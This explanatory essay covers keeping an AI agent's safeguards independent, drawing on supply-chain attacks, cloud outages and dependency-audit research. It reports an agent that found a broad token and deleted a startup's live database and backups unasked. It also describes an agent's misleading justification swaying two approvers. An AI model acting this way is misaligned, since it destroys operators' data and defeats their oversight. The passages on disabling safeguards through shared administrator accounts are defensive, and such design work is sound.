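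In October attackers compromised LiteLLM again. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the attack to a leaked key that nobody had revoked. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. PyPI had sensibly advised projects to require a review before each release, but the review is not an independent safeguard if attackers can approve the release with tokens from the same theft.

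Attackers compromised other packages in the same way. In May they published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, which developers use to check the inputs and outputs of AI models. Researchers found it within about two hours, according to *CVE-2026-45758 Detail* (NVD, 2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework in November stole credentials as soon as Python started. A policy check written in Python may not have loaded by then.

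In the server-maintenance example, the program check, the gateway and the judge model's service might all install LiteLLM. The package would then be an eighth component, listed in three of the five rows. The gateway is an especially attractive target if it holds the credentials that the company has taken away from the agent. The network proxy could still help, because the thieves' address wouldn't be on the approved list, but only if the gateway's traffic has to pass through it.

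PyPI recommends two defences. A *lock file* records the exact version and fingerprint of every package, so a new release isn't installed automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image used fixed versions and was unaffected by the March attack. A *cooldown* makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days, which would have been long enough to avoid the malicious versions in March and May. It also delays security fixes, unless the company makes an exception for them. Cooldowns depend on someone else finding the malware in the meantime, which is reasonable to expect, though not guaranteed, because PyPI works with researchers who scan new releases.

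### Releasing a change in stages

A company could release a new policy bundle, or a new version of a package, like this:

1. Load the change into the same program that will use it. A separate validator may share a mistaken assumption with the people who wrote the change, as CrowdStrike's did.
2. Install it on a small group of gateways that serve low-risk agents.
3. Send those gateways test requests, including harmful ones they must refuse.
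4. Wait long enough for unusual kinds of request to arrive, or create them deliberately. Google's faulty code passed through every region without once running.
5. Move on to a larger group if the results are good, and restore the old version automatically if they aren't.

A safeguard has to be tested with harmful requests because ordinary health checks look for crashes, errors and delays. A gateway that wrongly allows everything has none of these, and its users may even complain less.

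Some invented numbers show how much the stages can help. Suppose a change goes to 1% of gateways, then 10%, then all of them, and the checks at each stage catch nine bad changes in ten. If each stage's misses are independent, a bad change reaches on average

0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 100% = 2.8%

of the gateways. If every stage misses the same one change in ten, the average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. Repeating an identical test at each stage therefore adds little.

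A staged rollout can limit how many machines receive a bad change, but it may still leave an agent on those machines without a working safeguard. If the agent's program check and gateway both get the new bundle in the first stage, they can fail together. The company could instead update the program check first for half of the agents and the gateway first for the other half. Until the second update, every agent would have one safeguard on the old bundle, which would still refuse anything the new bundle wrongly allowed.

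The main argument against all this is that it's slow. Cloudflare sent its bot file everywhere within minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, and a company that has just discovered a dangerous permission won't want to wait three days to withdraw it. A sensible compromise is a separate emergency control that can only suspend an agent or remove a permission. The company should build and test this control in advance, as Google did with its off switch. Someone who misused the control could still stop useful work, but couldn't use it to give an agent new powers.

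### Cells, old settings and work without the control plane

A *cell* is a complete, separate copy of a service that handles a fixed share of its users. Cloudflare now divides the system that runs customers' programs into cells. One cell serves only free customers and receives changes first. A company with 200 agents could give each group of 20 its own gateway, rule store and judge service. A crash or overload in one cell would then leave the other 180 agents protected. Cells need separate releases as well as separate machines, because a faulty change sent to all ten at once could break them all.

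The next remedy, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale", is to keep the last settings that worked. If Cloudflare's bot system receives a file it can't read, it should now reject the file and continue with the old one. This works well for a file that is too large or has blank fields, but not for a readable file that contains a bad rule. As with a stale policy bundle, the old settings need an age limit, at least for risky actions.

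Finally, the data plane should be able to work without the control plane. A gateway that keeps its rules on its own disk can go on making decisions when the bundle server is down, unlike one that asks a central service about every call. Operators should also be able to repair the gateway when it isn't working. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers couldn't log in to the dashboard where they managed their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had also failed.

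### When a safeguard does not answer

When a check can't run, for example because a judge model times out or a policy server is unreachable, the system either lets the action proceed (*fails open*) or blocks it (*fails closed*).

Failing closed is safer against an attacker. If a judge fails open, anyone who can crash or overload it can switch off its protection. In Google's February outage, certain requests triggered the fault that reduced the safety filter's capacity. Customers received errors, so the filter appears to have failed closed, at least for those requests. If it had failed open, an attacker who discovered a request that triggered the fault could have used it to remove the filter.

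But failing closed blocks the agent whenever any required safeguard is down. Suppose an action needs approval from five safeguards, each available 99.9% of the time. If their outages are independent, all five are available 99.5% of the time, so the agent is blocked for about 44 hours a year, compared with about nine if the outages always coincided. The outages may also come when the agent is most useful. If a maintenance agent's policy server fails along with other systems, the agent can't restart that server or free the disk space the server needs.

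Google responded to the June 2025 outage by making Service Control fail open, so that requests go through if a check fails. That makes sense for a quota, since the worst result is usually that a customer uses too much of something, but it would be reckless for a check on who may read a database. Cloudflare's teams reviewed each failure separately and chose whether the system should fail open or closed in that case, which suits safeguards better.

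For an AI agent, the choice should depend mainly on whether the company can undo the action. The server-maintenance agent might follow these rules when its judge model is unavailable:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | What happens without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Read a server's temperature | Nothing to undo | Proceed |
| Restart a service on a test machine | Yes, within minutes | Proceed if the gateway and the log are working |
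| Install an update on a live server | Usually, from a recent backup | Wait, then ask a person |
| Delete old files to free disk space | Only if copies exist | Move the files elsewhere and delete them later |
| Send customer data to an outside address | No | Refuse |

The row on deleting files shows a useful technique, replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one that solves the immediate problem. The company should write these rules into the gateway beforehand rather than let the agent decide whether an action is reversible, because a compromised agent could describe any action as harmless. Rules like these might have stopped Azure SRE Agent from shutting down a virtual machine while some of its safety checks were unavailable.

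Reversibility also depends on the other safeguards. Nobody can undo an action they don't know about, so an agent should do much less when the log store is down. If several safeguards stop responding at the same time, the failures probably share a cause, which could be an attack. The gateway should then allow only the safest actions, even if each safeguard's own rule would permit more.

When the judge recovers, hundreds of waiting requests may reach it at once and overload it again, as happened to Google's database. To prevent this, Google makes each program wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure. The judge should also assess the waiting actions against current conditions, because a restart that was sensible an hour ago may now interrupt a server that someone has since repaired.

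An operator can test all of this by switching off the judge in a copy of the system and asking the agent to do each thing in the table. The test is worth repeating with a judge that answers promptly but approves everything, because a timeout rule will never detect that failure.

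## Shared administrators

Every safeguard needs someone who can update, repair and switch it off. If one account can do this to two safeguards, anyone who takes over that account can disable both, even if they have different code, rules, keys and machines. In the server-maintenance example, administrator account A controls three safeguards. An intruder with that account can set the gateway to allow everything, configure the judge model's service to stop waiting for a verdict, and turn off the logging system's alarm, without having to evade any of them.

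Safeguards often remain connected even when each has its own administrator account. An *effective administrator* of a safeguard is any person, program or agent that can change it or can obtain the right to change it. Most companies have more effective administrators than their administrator lists show.

### Indirect routes to a safeguard

On March 11, 2026, an attacker wiped laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers at Stryker, a medical technology company. Stryker (2026) confirmed that the attacker used Microsoft Intune, a legitimate tool for managing a company's devices. The security company SOCRadar cites press reports that the attacker took over an administrator's account, created a second one with the highest privileges, and wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. Stryker has not confirmed that sequence. Staff who run a device-management tool can erase the machines that safeguards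 run on, even if they have no formal role in any safeguard.

Device management is one of several indirect routes:

| Route | How someone could use it to switch off a safeguard |
|---|---|
| Password reset | A help-desk worker resets the gateway administrator's password and logs in with the new one |
| Group membership | The gateway obeys everyone in a certain group, and the group's owner adds a member |
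| Identity provider | An intruder in the company's central login service issues a valid login for any administrator |
| Device management | Someone sends a script to the administrator's laptop and acts through a session that is already open |
| Cloud root account | The holder of the top account in the company's cloud organisation takes over or closes the accounts that run both safeguards |
| Build pipeline | Someone with control of the system that builds and installs the company's software replaces both safeguards with altered versions |

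In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, an Authentication Administrator can reset some users' passwords and also manage their other login methods. Requiring a phone or a hardware key as well as a password may therefore not keep that administrator out of those users' accounts.

Entra protects its own administrators better than it protects the people who run other systems. According to Microsoft, only the two most powerful roles can reset the password of someone in a "role-assignable" group, which is a group that can hold Entra roles. Six roles, including Helpdesk Administrator, can reset the password of a user who has no administrator role and belongs to no such group. If an ordinary group determines who administers the gateway, those administrators fall into this second category, and the help desk can reset their passwords.

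### Tracing control backwards

Finding effective administrators means starting from the right to change a safeguard and working backwards. One step back is not enough because control is transitive. If A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C, as Shamir (2024) explains in *The Security Principle Every Attacker Needs to Follow*. Shamir also sets out the *clean source principle*, which requires everything that a system's security depends on to be as trustworthy as the system itself. A laptop used to administer the gateway therefore needs as much protection as the gateway.

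For each safeguard, an operator can proceed like this:

1. Write down every change that would disable the safeguard, such as editing its settings, stopping its program, deleting its machine or routing traffic around it.
2. List every account, group and program with permission to make one of those changes.
3. For each entry, add everyone who can obtain its rights by resetting a password, joining a group, issuing a login, controlling a machine where someone uses the account, or reading a stored token.
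4. Repeat step 3 for the new entries until no more appear. If a route needs two accounts together, record them as a pair.
5. Compare the finished lists. Anyone who appears on two of them can disable both safeguards.

In the server-maintenance example, A and the network team's account, N, look independent. Suppose the people who use these accounts all have company laptops, and one device administrator, who isn't listed in the table, can run scripts on every laptop. That administrator can use A to disable the gateway, the judge and the logging system, and N to disable the proxy. If the employee who signs policy bundles also has a company laptop, the administrator can get a bad bundle signed, which disables the program check, and so can disable all five safeguards.

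Petri, an IT publication, follows the chain as far as the administrators' hardware and the media used to install their operating systems. Few operators will investigate all of that for every safeguard, but they should at least reach the login service, the device-management tool and the build pipeline, because separate chains are most likely to meet there. Microsoft says that any system that can manage or broker access to privileged roles, such as an automation script, needs the same protection as the roles themselves. It also advises having fewer than five Global Administrators, the most powerful role in Entra, but a company can meet that target and still have dozens of people or systems with effectively the same power.

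Software can do much of the tracing. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) mapped an organisation with about 198,000 machines and 92,000 accounts, recording who had logged in to which machine, who belonged to which group, and which people and groups had administrator rights on which machines. The study picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had used while it ran. From 981 of them, an intruder could have gone on to control more than 1,000 others by using the accounts of people who had logged in.

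The program proposed rights and logins to remove, and a person accepted or rejected each proposal. The first 78 changes cut the number of machines from 981 to 453. Ten rounds took less than three hours and left 41. A simpler approach, which stripped rights from the most powerful groups and restricted where powerful accounts could log in, left more than 240. A right that looks minor can matter a great deal because of the access it leads to, so it helps to examine the whole map.

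These results come from a model of one organisation's 2007 data, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The map also left out software flaws, which give intruders other ways in. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail because such a map would show an attacker how to break in. For the same reason, an operator should guard its list of effective administrators and keep it away from its agents.

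### Agents with an administrator's rights

If the gateway runs on one of the servers that the maintenance agent updates, the agent administers its own gateway. Moving the gateway to a separate host, as an earlier section suggested, achieves little if the agent also maintains that host. The company should keep the agent from maintaining any machine that runs a safeguard and have someone else update those machines.

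An agent can also inherit permissions from the person who starts it. In December 2025, part of AWS's Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, went down. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the outage lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's sources said AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

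Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames a misconfigured role and says the same problem could have occurred with any tool or a manual change. Its spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Both accounts can be true. An agent looking for the quickest fix may immediately use an excessive permission that was harmless for years because the engineer never thought to use it.

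Agents should have their own accounts, with fewer rights than the people who start them. The design proposed for the Azure SRE Agent is similar, with limits based on the caller's role. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and that any authority agents delegate should expire and include a record of who granted it.

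### The PocketOS deletion

A separate account for the agent doesn't help if the agent can find a more powerful credential. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it used a single command. The agent had been doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing.

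PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Railway's Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, the storage that held the live data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it had decided that doing so was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

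According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the company created the token to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning of its wider powers. The token was the broadest kind Railway offers, with access to everything in the account. The same credential could therefore be used to manage domains, delete live data and delete the backups.

Crane and Railway describe the loss of the backups differently. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports Crane's claim that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway later recovered all the data. It also keeps disaster backups at another site regardless of what customers choose, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether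 the recovery used them.

A backup protects against an agent only if no credential within the agent's reach can delete both copies. Splitting the token's permissions between two tokens would have helped PocketOS only if the second token had been stored out of the agent's reach, because an agent that searches a laptop can find two tokens as easily as one. In the safest arrangement, the live system can add backups but not delete them, and only a person whose login is never used on the machines where agents work can delete them.

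### Separation of duties

*Separation of duties* means dividing the rights needed for a sensitive action so that no one person can complete it alone. In the server-maintenance example, the company could replace account A with three accounts and give them to three teams. The separation only has to ensure that each serious harm has at least one safeguard that can't be disabled by anyone who can disable the others.

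New accounts bring little benefit if they all use the same login service, since whoever controls that service can log in to any of them. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* warns that an attacker who compromises the systems that decide on access can often control everything else indirectly. A company could keep the administrators of one safeguard, such as the log store, in a separate login service and have them use separate laptops. It would then have to remove former employees in two places, and an intruder could use any account it forgot.

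Many companies make administrators connect through a *jump host*, a guarded machine that sits between their laptops and the servers. Shamir considers this inadequate because whoever controls the laptop also controls the session passing through the jump host. The laptop itself has to be reserved for administration.

### Two-person approval

A week after the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval before anyone wipes devices, runs scripts or changes roles. Microsoft Intune offers this as Multi Admin Approval. The rule also applies to Global Administrators, and nobody can approve their own request.

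The rule requires two accounts, and an intruder may be able to supply both. If the reports about Stryker are right, the attacker created an administrator account during the attack. Someone who can create an account and add it to the group of approvers can submit a change with one account and approve it with the other. Someone other than the administrators who submit changes should therefore control who can approve them. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems but, according to The Stack, did not specify who counts as a peer.

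Some programs can also bypass Multi Admin Approval. According to Recast Software, it covered only people until June 2026, so a script with its own token could change protected settings without approval. Scripts now need approval too, and Microsoft says that no application can approve a request. However, an administrator can exempt an application from the policy. An agent working through an exempt application needs no approval, but its operator may still believe that two people check every change.

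#### Two approvers and one summary

Suppose an agent asks to delete a storage volume, describing it as "unused, left over from testing", and two people read this and approve. They have separate accounts, laptops and managers, but both rely on the agent's description, so if it is false they will probably both be wrong. Intune includes the requester's written justification in each approval request, so an agent that submits requests could write that justification.

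Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts one harmful request in ten, independently. Both would accept one in a hundred. Now suppose that in 5% of harmful requests the agent's summary is so misleading that everyone who relies on it approves. Then

P(both approve) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² ≈ 0.06

The shared summary makes a wrongful approval about six times as likely. A third approver who reads the same summary would reduce that probability only to 5.1%.

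Giving the second approver different evidence would help more. They could see the exact command the gateway received and the volume's recent activity, and read the agent's summary only after deciding. They would then notice if the database on an "unused" volume had answered a query a minute earlier. Railway's dashboard could supply part of this evidence, since it lists the differences a set of changes would make and lets users review them before anything takes effect. The agent would no longer be writing the evidence for its own request, though the approvers would still share whatever system produced the list or the activity record.

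### Time-limited rights

An administrator who needs powerful rights for one hour a month can hold them for only that hour. Microsoft's *Enforcing Zero Standing Access* describes an arrangement in which users have no privileges by default. They request the rights they need for a task, and the rights expire afterwards. An intruder who steals an account at a random moment can usually do very little with it.

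Temporary administrator rights work less well against an agent that has a legitimate reason to request them. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an agent with rights for an hour has plenty of time to do damage. The rights need to be narrow as well as short-lived. Whoever approves the requests, or can edit the rules for approving them, is also in effect an administrator. Expiry has no effect if the safeguard never checks the rights again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can keep using an out-of-date permission.

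### Logs that administrators cannot erase

Write-once storage lets a program add records but doesn't let anyone change or delete them until a set date. If another party, such as a different company or a parent organisation, holds the storage, an intruder with every administrator account at the company that produced the records still can't delete them. The six agencies recommend a weaker version for ordinary logs, in which a person reviews any deletion request before it takes effect.

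A log of this kind doesn't stop anything by itself, and it preserves false records along with true ones. An administrator may also be able to keep new records from reaching the log without touching those already stored. The other party should therefore raise an alarm when records stop arriving, and the company should sometimes stop them on purpose to check whether it does.

### Emergency access

These restrictions can prevent a repair when the login service is down or the approvers are asleep. Companies therefore keep an emergency account, often called a "break-glass" account, that bypasses the usual approvals. Microsoft advises documenting this route in advance and reviewing every change made through it.

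One emergency account for all the safeguards would undo their separation. Each safeguard needs its own emergency account, which should not depend on the login service it is meant to replace. Two people could each hold half of the password, and any use of the account should set off an alarm outside the company's systems. An attacker might also create an emergency, for example by wiping the approvers' laptops, because staff under pressure will turn to the account with the fewest checks.

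### Companies too small for separate teams

A company with four employees can't staff three security teams. If it tries, the same person will probably hold all three accounts. Giving each account to a different person could leave nobody able to fix the gateway on a Sunday. This is a serious objection to requiring separate administrators, since small companies use agents partly because they are short of people.

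When a single administrator manages several safeguards, the easiest partial fix is to use separate accounts and keep the powerful ones off any machine where an agent runs. This protects against a stolen password or an agent that searches the disk, but not against a dishonest administrator.

The company could also pay an outside custodian, such as an IT firm, to hold the right to delete backups or to give the second approval. The custodian has to know enough about the business to recognize a strange request and refuse it. If the custodian serves hundreds of clients through one account, that account becomes a failure domain they all share.

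Delays need no extra staff. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour wait on dashboard deletions to deletions made through its API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). A company can likewise impose a two-day wait on any change that loosens a safeguard's rules, while letting changes that tighten them take effect immediately. The account that requests a change must not be able to shorten the wait. A two-day wait can also run out over a weekend, since a deletion requested on Friday evening becomes final on Sunday evening.

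Somebody has to notice the change during the delay. The alert should go to a person who can't make the change, perhaps a co-founder or the company's accountant, because an intruder with the administrator's account could delete an alert sent to the administrator. This person needs no technical skill, only a plain-language message, sent to a phone or mailbox that the administrator doesn't control, and the ability to block the change until they have spoken to the administrator.

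## Finding the dependencies that safeguards share

The table for the server-maintenance agent gives an incomplete list of the safeguards' components. It omits a device administrator who can run scripts on every laptop and any software package that several safeguards install. The company needs a way to find such components and work out how much each one matters.

Cloud engineers have a similar problem when they keep copies of data on several servers, then discover during an outage that all the servers depended on one network switch. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*, proposed checking for shared dependencies before anything breaks. Their system, INDaaS, collects data on what each server needs, finds the smallest groups of components whose failure would disable all the copies, and ranks those groups.

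### From an inventory to a fault graph

To start an INDaaS audit, a person names the systems to compare and the kinds of dependency to include. Existing tools then gather the data. One infers network connections from traffic, another lists each machine's hardware, and a third lists the packages each program needs. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015), a doctoral thesis based on the same work, explains how INDaaS turns this data into a *fault graph*.

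The top of the graph is the event the operator fears. Below it are the failures that could cause it, connected by gates. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if everything beneath it has failed, while an OR gate does so if anything beneath it has failed. In the server-maintenance example, the top event is the failure of all five safeguards, so an AND gate joins them. Each safeguard has an OR gate over the components in its row of the table:

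(R or B or K) and (B or K or A) and (A or M) and N and (A or S)

A fault graph can also include backups within a safeguard. If the company replaced K with three keys, any two of which could sign a policy bundle, K would become a gate that passes a failure upwards once a thief has two of them. A quick audit can ignore such backups by treating every internal gate as an OR gate. Zhai points out that this may overstate the risk but never understates it.

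The method suits safeguards better than the original tools do. INDaaS collects network, hardware and software dependencies, so the company would have to add keys, accounts and policy bundles from its own records. INDaaS is also meant to prevent outages, so the company would have to count compromises instead. Without these changes, an INDaaS report might rank a network switch first and leave out the signing key.

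### The five minimal failure sets

A *minimal failure set* is a group of components that disables every safeguard if all of them fail, but not if any one of them still works. Zhai calls it a minimal risk group, and safety engineers call it a minimal cut set. In the example, all five safeguards would be disabled if A, N, R and S failed together, but that set isn't minimal because the failure of A, N and R is enough.

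The exact method works from the bottom of the graph upwards. At an OR gate, it collects the sets from all the branches below. At an AND gate, it joins each set from one branch with each set from the others. It then discards any set that contains a smaller one. Joining all five safeguards at once would produce 3 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 36 combinations, so it is easier to work in stages:

1. Start with the program check and the gateway. B alone disables both, and so does K. Otherwise it takes R and A together.
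2. Take the judge model and the logging system. A alone disables both, or M and S can do it together.
3. Join each result from step 1 with each from step 2. This gives six combinations, but R, A, M and S drops out because it contains R and A, which is already on the list.
4. Add N to each remaining set, since nothing else disables the network proxy.

Five minimal failure sets remain:

- A, N and R
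- A, N and B
- A, N and K
- M, S, N and B
- M, S, N and K

Three failures can therefore defeat five safeguards. The case to plan for is one in which the agent's runtime, R, is already compromised, and an attacker needs to compromise only the administrator account, A, and the network team's account, N.

The sets also help the company decide what to fix. N is in all five, so protecting that account better helps against every set. Adding a sixth safeguard that A can switch off would leave the three smallest sets unchanged. But if the company split A into three independent accounts, one each for the gateway, the judge and the logging system, the smallest sets would have four components. Even with the runtime compromised, an attacker would need four more failures instead of two.

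A missing entry can completely change the answer. The device administrator can disable all five safeguards and so forms a minimal failure set alone. If the program check, the gateway and the judge's service all install the same package, a malicious release of that package adds two more sets, one containing the package, N and A, and another containing the package, N and S.

### Ranking the sets

INDaaS can rank the sets by size, which requires no estimates. A set with one component means no redundancy. INDaaS can also rank the sets by relative importance, which is the probability that everything in a set fails, divided by the probability of the top event.

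Suppose the chance of compromise in a year is 0.2 for R, 0.05 for B, 0.02 for A and 0.01 for each of the others, all independent. The chance that all five safeguards fail is then about 0.00005. The chance that A, N and R all fail is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00004, so the relative importance of that set is about 0.8. If the company assumes the runtime is already compromised, the chance that all five safeguards fail rises about fourfold, to 0.0002.

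These probabilities are invented, and a company's real estimates might not be much more reliable. For safeguards, it is usually better to rank sets by size first, then use probabilities to choose between sets of the same size.

### Exact search and random sampling

You can search a graph of seven components by hand, but an exact search can take exponentially longer as the graph grows. INDaaS therefore offers a faster method based on random sampling. In each round, the program flips a coin to mark each component as failed or working, then checks whether the top event occurs. If it does, the program records the failed components as a failure set.

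In the example, 34 of the 128 possible combinations disable all five safeguards, so about 27% of rounds would record something. Many of the recorded sets would contain components that aren't needed to disable the safeguards. A formula in Zhai's thesis gives an average of about 292 rounds to hit all five minimal sets exactly. An operator can speed this up by removing components from each recorded set one at a time for as long as the top event still occurs.

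Zhai compared the two methods on a simulated data centre with 4,176 devices. The exact search took 1,046 minutes, while a million rounds of sampling took 90 minutes and found 92% of the minimal sets. Zhai and colleagues report in their conference slides that the exact search took about 40 hours on 30,528 devices. Finding 92% of the sets helps an engineer remove the worst weaknesses in a large network, but an attacker may find one of the sets that sampling missed. The graph around one company's agents will usually be small enough for an exact search.

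### Two hidden dependencies in the case studies

In one case study, Zhai modelled an operator who wants to keep two copies of a service in different racks of a real data centre's network. Only 27 of the 190 possible pairs of racks (14%) had no unexpected shared point of failure.

Another case used a small laboratory cloud with four servers. The researchers ran a storage service on two virtual machines so that it would keep running if one failed. INDaaS reported that a single server could take down both. The cloud software chose at random among the least busy servers and had put both on the same one. The researchers then moved the service to two separate servers. A company that runs its gateway and its judge on two virtual machines in a cloud could have the same problem without any mistake by its staff.

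### Comparing suppliers that keep their dependencies secret

A company can't draw this part of the graph for its suppliers. The firm that provides the judge model and the firm that hosts the gateway may use the same data centre or login service, but both may consider that a trade secret. INDaaS includes a way to compare their lists without revealing the entries:

1. Each supplier lists its components under standard names, such as a router's internet address or a package's name and version.
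2. It replaces each entry with a fingerprint, encrypts the fingerprints with its own key, shuffles them and passes the list to the next supplier.
3. Each supplier in turn encrypts and shuffles the lists it receives, until every supplier has encrypted every list.
4. The suppliers share the results and count the matches.

The method works because this kind of encryption gives the same result whatever order the suppliers apply their keys in. A component on two lists therefore becomes the same string on both, but nobody can tell which component it is. With three suppliers and 100,000 components each, the calculation takes about 200 seconds.

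The result is a score called the Jaccard similarity, the number of components that appear on all the lists divided by the number that appear on any of them. In an example from the researchers' slides, two clouds use the same two power sources, but each has its own internet provider. They share two of four components, so the score is 0.5. In a test with four data-storage programs, the pair with the least in common, MongoDB and CouchDB, scored 0.14, while Riak and MongoDB scored 0.51.

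This score can be badly misleading for safeguards. Suppose two suppliers list 1,000 components each and share only the login service that their administrators use. The score is 1/1,999, or about 0.0005, which makes the safeguards look almost completely separate, yet whoever controls that service may be able to disable both. The number of matches is more useful than the score, and a single match is reason enough to ask the suppliers about it. Matching names that include version numbers also misses some overlap, because one flaw may affect several versions of a package.

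Suppliers also have a reason to leave entries out, since a shorter list makes them look more independent. Zhai suggests suppliers sign and keep the lists they used, so an outside inspector can check those lists later. A company with enough bargaining power could require its suppliers to disclose a few important dependencies, such as the login service and the cloud provider.

### Repeating the audit after each change

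Zhai, Piskac and colleagues (2017), in *An Auditing Language for Preventing Correlated Failures in the Cloud*, made such audits easier to write. Their system, RepAudit, has a small programming language for questions about fault graphs. A program for the machines that run the gateway and the judge might look like this:

```
let gateway = Server("10.1.0.5");
let judge = Server("10.1.0.6");
let pair = [gateway, judge];
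let graph = FaultGraph(pair);
let list = RankRCG(graph, 5, SIZE);
print(list);
```

It prints the five smallest sets of network components whose failure would cut off both machines. The researchers count 5 lines of code to find and rank such sets in their language, compared with 244 and 433 lines for programs based on the exact and sampling methods. RepAudit uses a solver, a program that searches efficiently for ways to make a logical formula true. With it, RepAudit found the 20 most critical sets among 30,528 devices within 20 minutes. RepAudit covers only network dependencies and can't compare suppliers that keep their lists private.

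A single audit soon goes out of date. *Check before You Change*, by Zhai, Chen and colleagues, describes a later system, CloudCanary, that repeats the audit after every change. It stores the results for each part of the graph with a fingerprint of that part. When a part changes, only its fingerprint and those of the parts above it change, so CloudCanary can reuse the other results. In the example, a new log store would mean re-auditing the logging system and recombining the results at the top of the graph, but not re-auditing the other four safeguards.

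CloudCanary re-audited a service with 1,183,360 components within 8 minutes. In a simulated week with 52 updates, it finished every audit before the next update arrived, while INDaaS finished one. RepAudit's 2017 paper reported 100% accuracy, but in the CloudCanary tests RepAudit found 96% of the 50 most critical sets on the smallest service and 68% on the largest. Two researchers worked on both systems, so the lower figures did not come from a rival team.

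The most persuasive result comes from a record of more than 300 real updates at a large service provider. The engineers there were trained in reliability, but said they hadn't known about more than half of the failure sets CloudCanary found. One update sent all requests to an authentication service on a single machine. Another put the main and backup power sources for several racks in the same cluster, where failures had already caused hours of downtime.

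There is a strong case for applying this to agents, because a new model, package or policy bundle can arrive any day. *Looking Forward* (2025), a review of the reliability of agentic AI, recommends mapping dependencies across every layer from the power supply to the agent. For a company with a few dozen components, the calculation takes almost no time, and most of the work is keeping the inventory up to date. A sensible rule is to block any change that creates a smaller minimal failure set until someone has reviewed it.

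### Dependencies missing from the graph

Some dependencies are outside the operator's control. Zhai and colleagues give the example of two internet providers that use the same undersea cable without their customers' knowledge. The customers could not discover this by inspecting their own networks.

Tools that infer dependencies from traffic can also miss those needed only in an emergency. A network tool in Zhai's thesis discards infrequent connections as noise. By its formula, for a service that handles 10,000 requests, the tool ignores any connection that occurs 100 times or fewer. That would exclude an emergency login service that staff use twice a year, even though someone who took it over might be able to change every safeguard.

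The inventory can also miss shared code. The package tool lists the dependencies a program declares, so it won't show code that a developer copied into two programs. CloudCanary doesn't examine configuration files, which may contain the same mistake for two safeguards. Its gates also treat each failure as complete, although a faulty component may affect one safeguard and not another.

Other dependencies exist only in people's habits. The same engineer may silence the alarms on both the gateway and the logging system during maintenance, or keep two passwords in one notebook. The company can find some of these by asking staff to describe their last repair step by step, since people often leave workarounds out of the official instructions.

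### Breaking components on purpose

*Fault injection* means breaking a component to see what else stops working. The company can do this in a test copy of its system, with invented customer data and a harmful request that every safeguard should stop. It should send the request to each safeguard separately, because otherwise the first refusal would hide what the rest would have done.

A check that looks sound in the code may behave differently when something it depends on is unavailable. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call an AI model and act on its reply. Of these, 82% had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers considered necessary. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, an optional policy check asks a model whether to allow an action. If the request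 fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the check allows the action before two later guards, which would have refused it, can run. Disconnecting the model in a test would expose this.

There are three basic ways to break a component:

| Test | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Disable | Stop the judge model | Its service holds the action, and the other four safeguards still work |
| Corrupt | Install a correctly signed bundle that allows the copy | The program check and the gateway allow it, but the other three safeguards still work |
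| Revoke | Withdraw the bundle-signing key | The program check and the gateway reject new bundles signed with it, and staff can install a new key |

A disabled check should usually fail closed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, forbids a robot from carrying out the model's raw command when the authorisation program has crashed. The operator can approve a few emergency actions, such as stopping, in advance.

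Corrupted data needs as much testing as lost connections. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a test program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' replies to imitate twelve kinds of fault. Five agent set-ups passed about nine in ten tests in which tool calls failed, but slightly under half of those in which tools returned bad data. The program tested agents, but a safeguard could also mishandle bad data.

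Testers should check each safeguard's own record and not rely on whether the agent finished its task. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made protective steps fail, including scans for sensitive information, backups and access checks. Some agents carried on without the protection, and most of those still completed the task, so checking only for task completion would have missed the problem.

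#### Which failures to test

The company can start by breaking the seven components one at a time and comparing the results with the table. If the proxy stops blocking traffic when the testers misuse account A, account A belongs in the proxy's row too.

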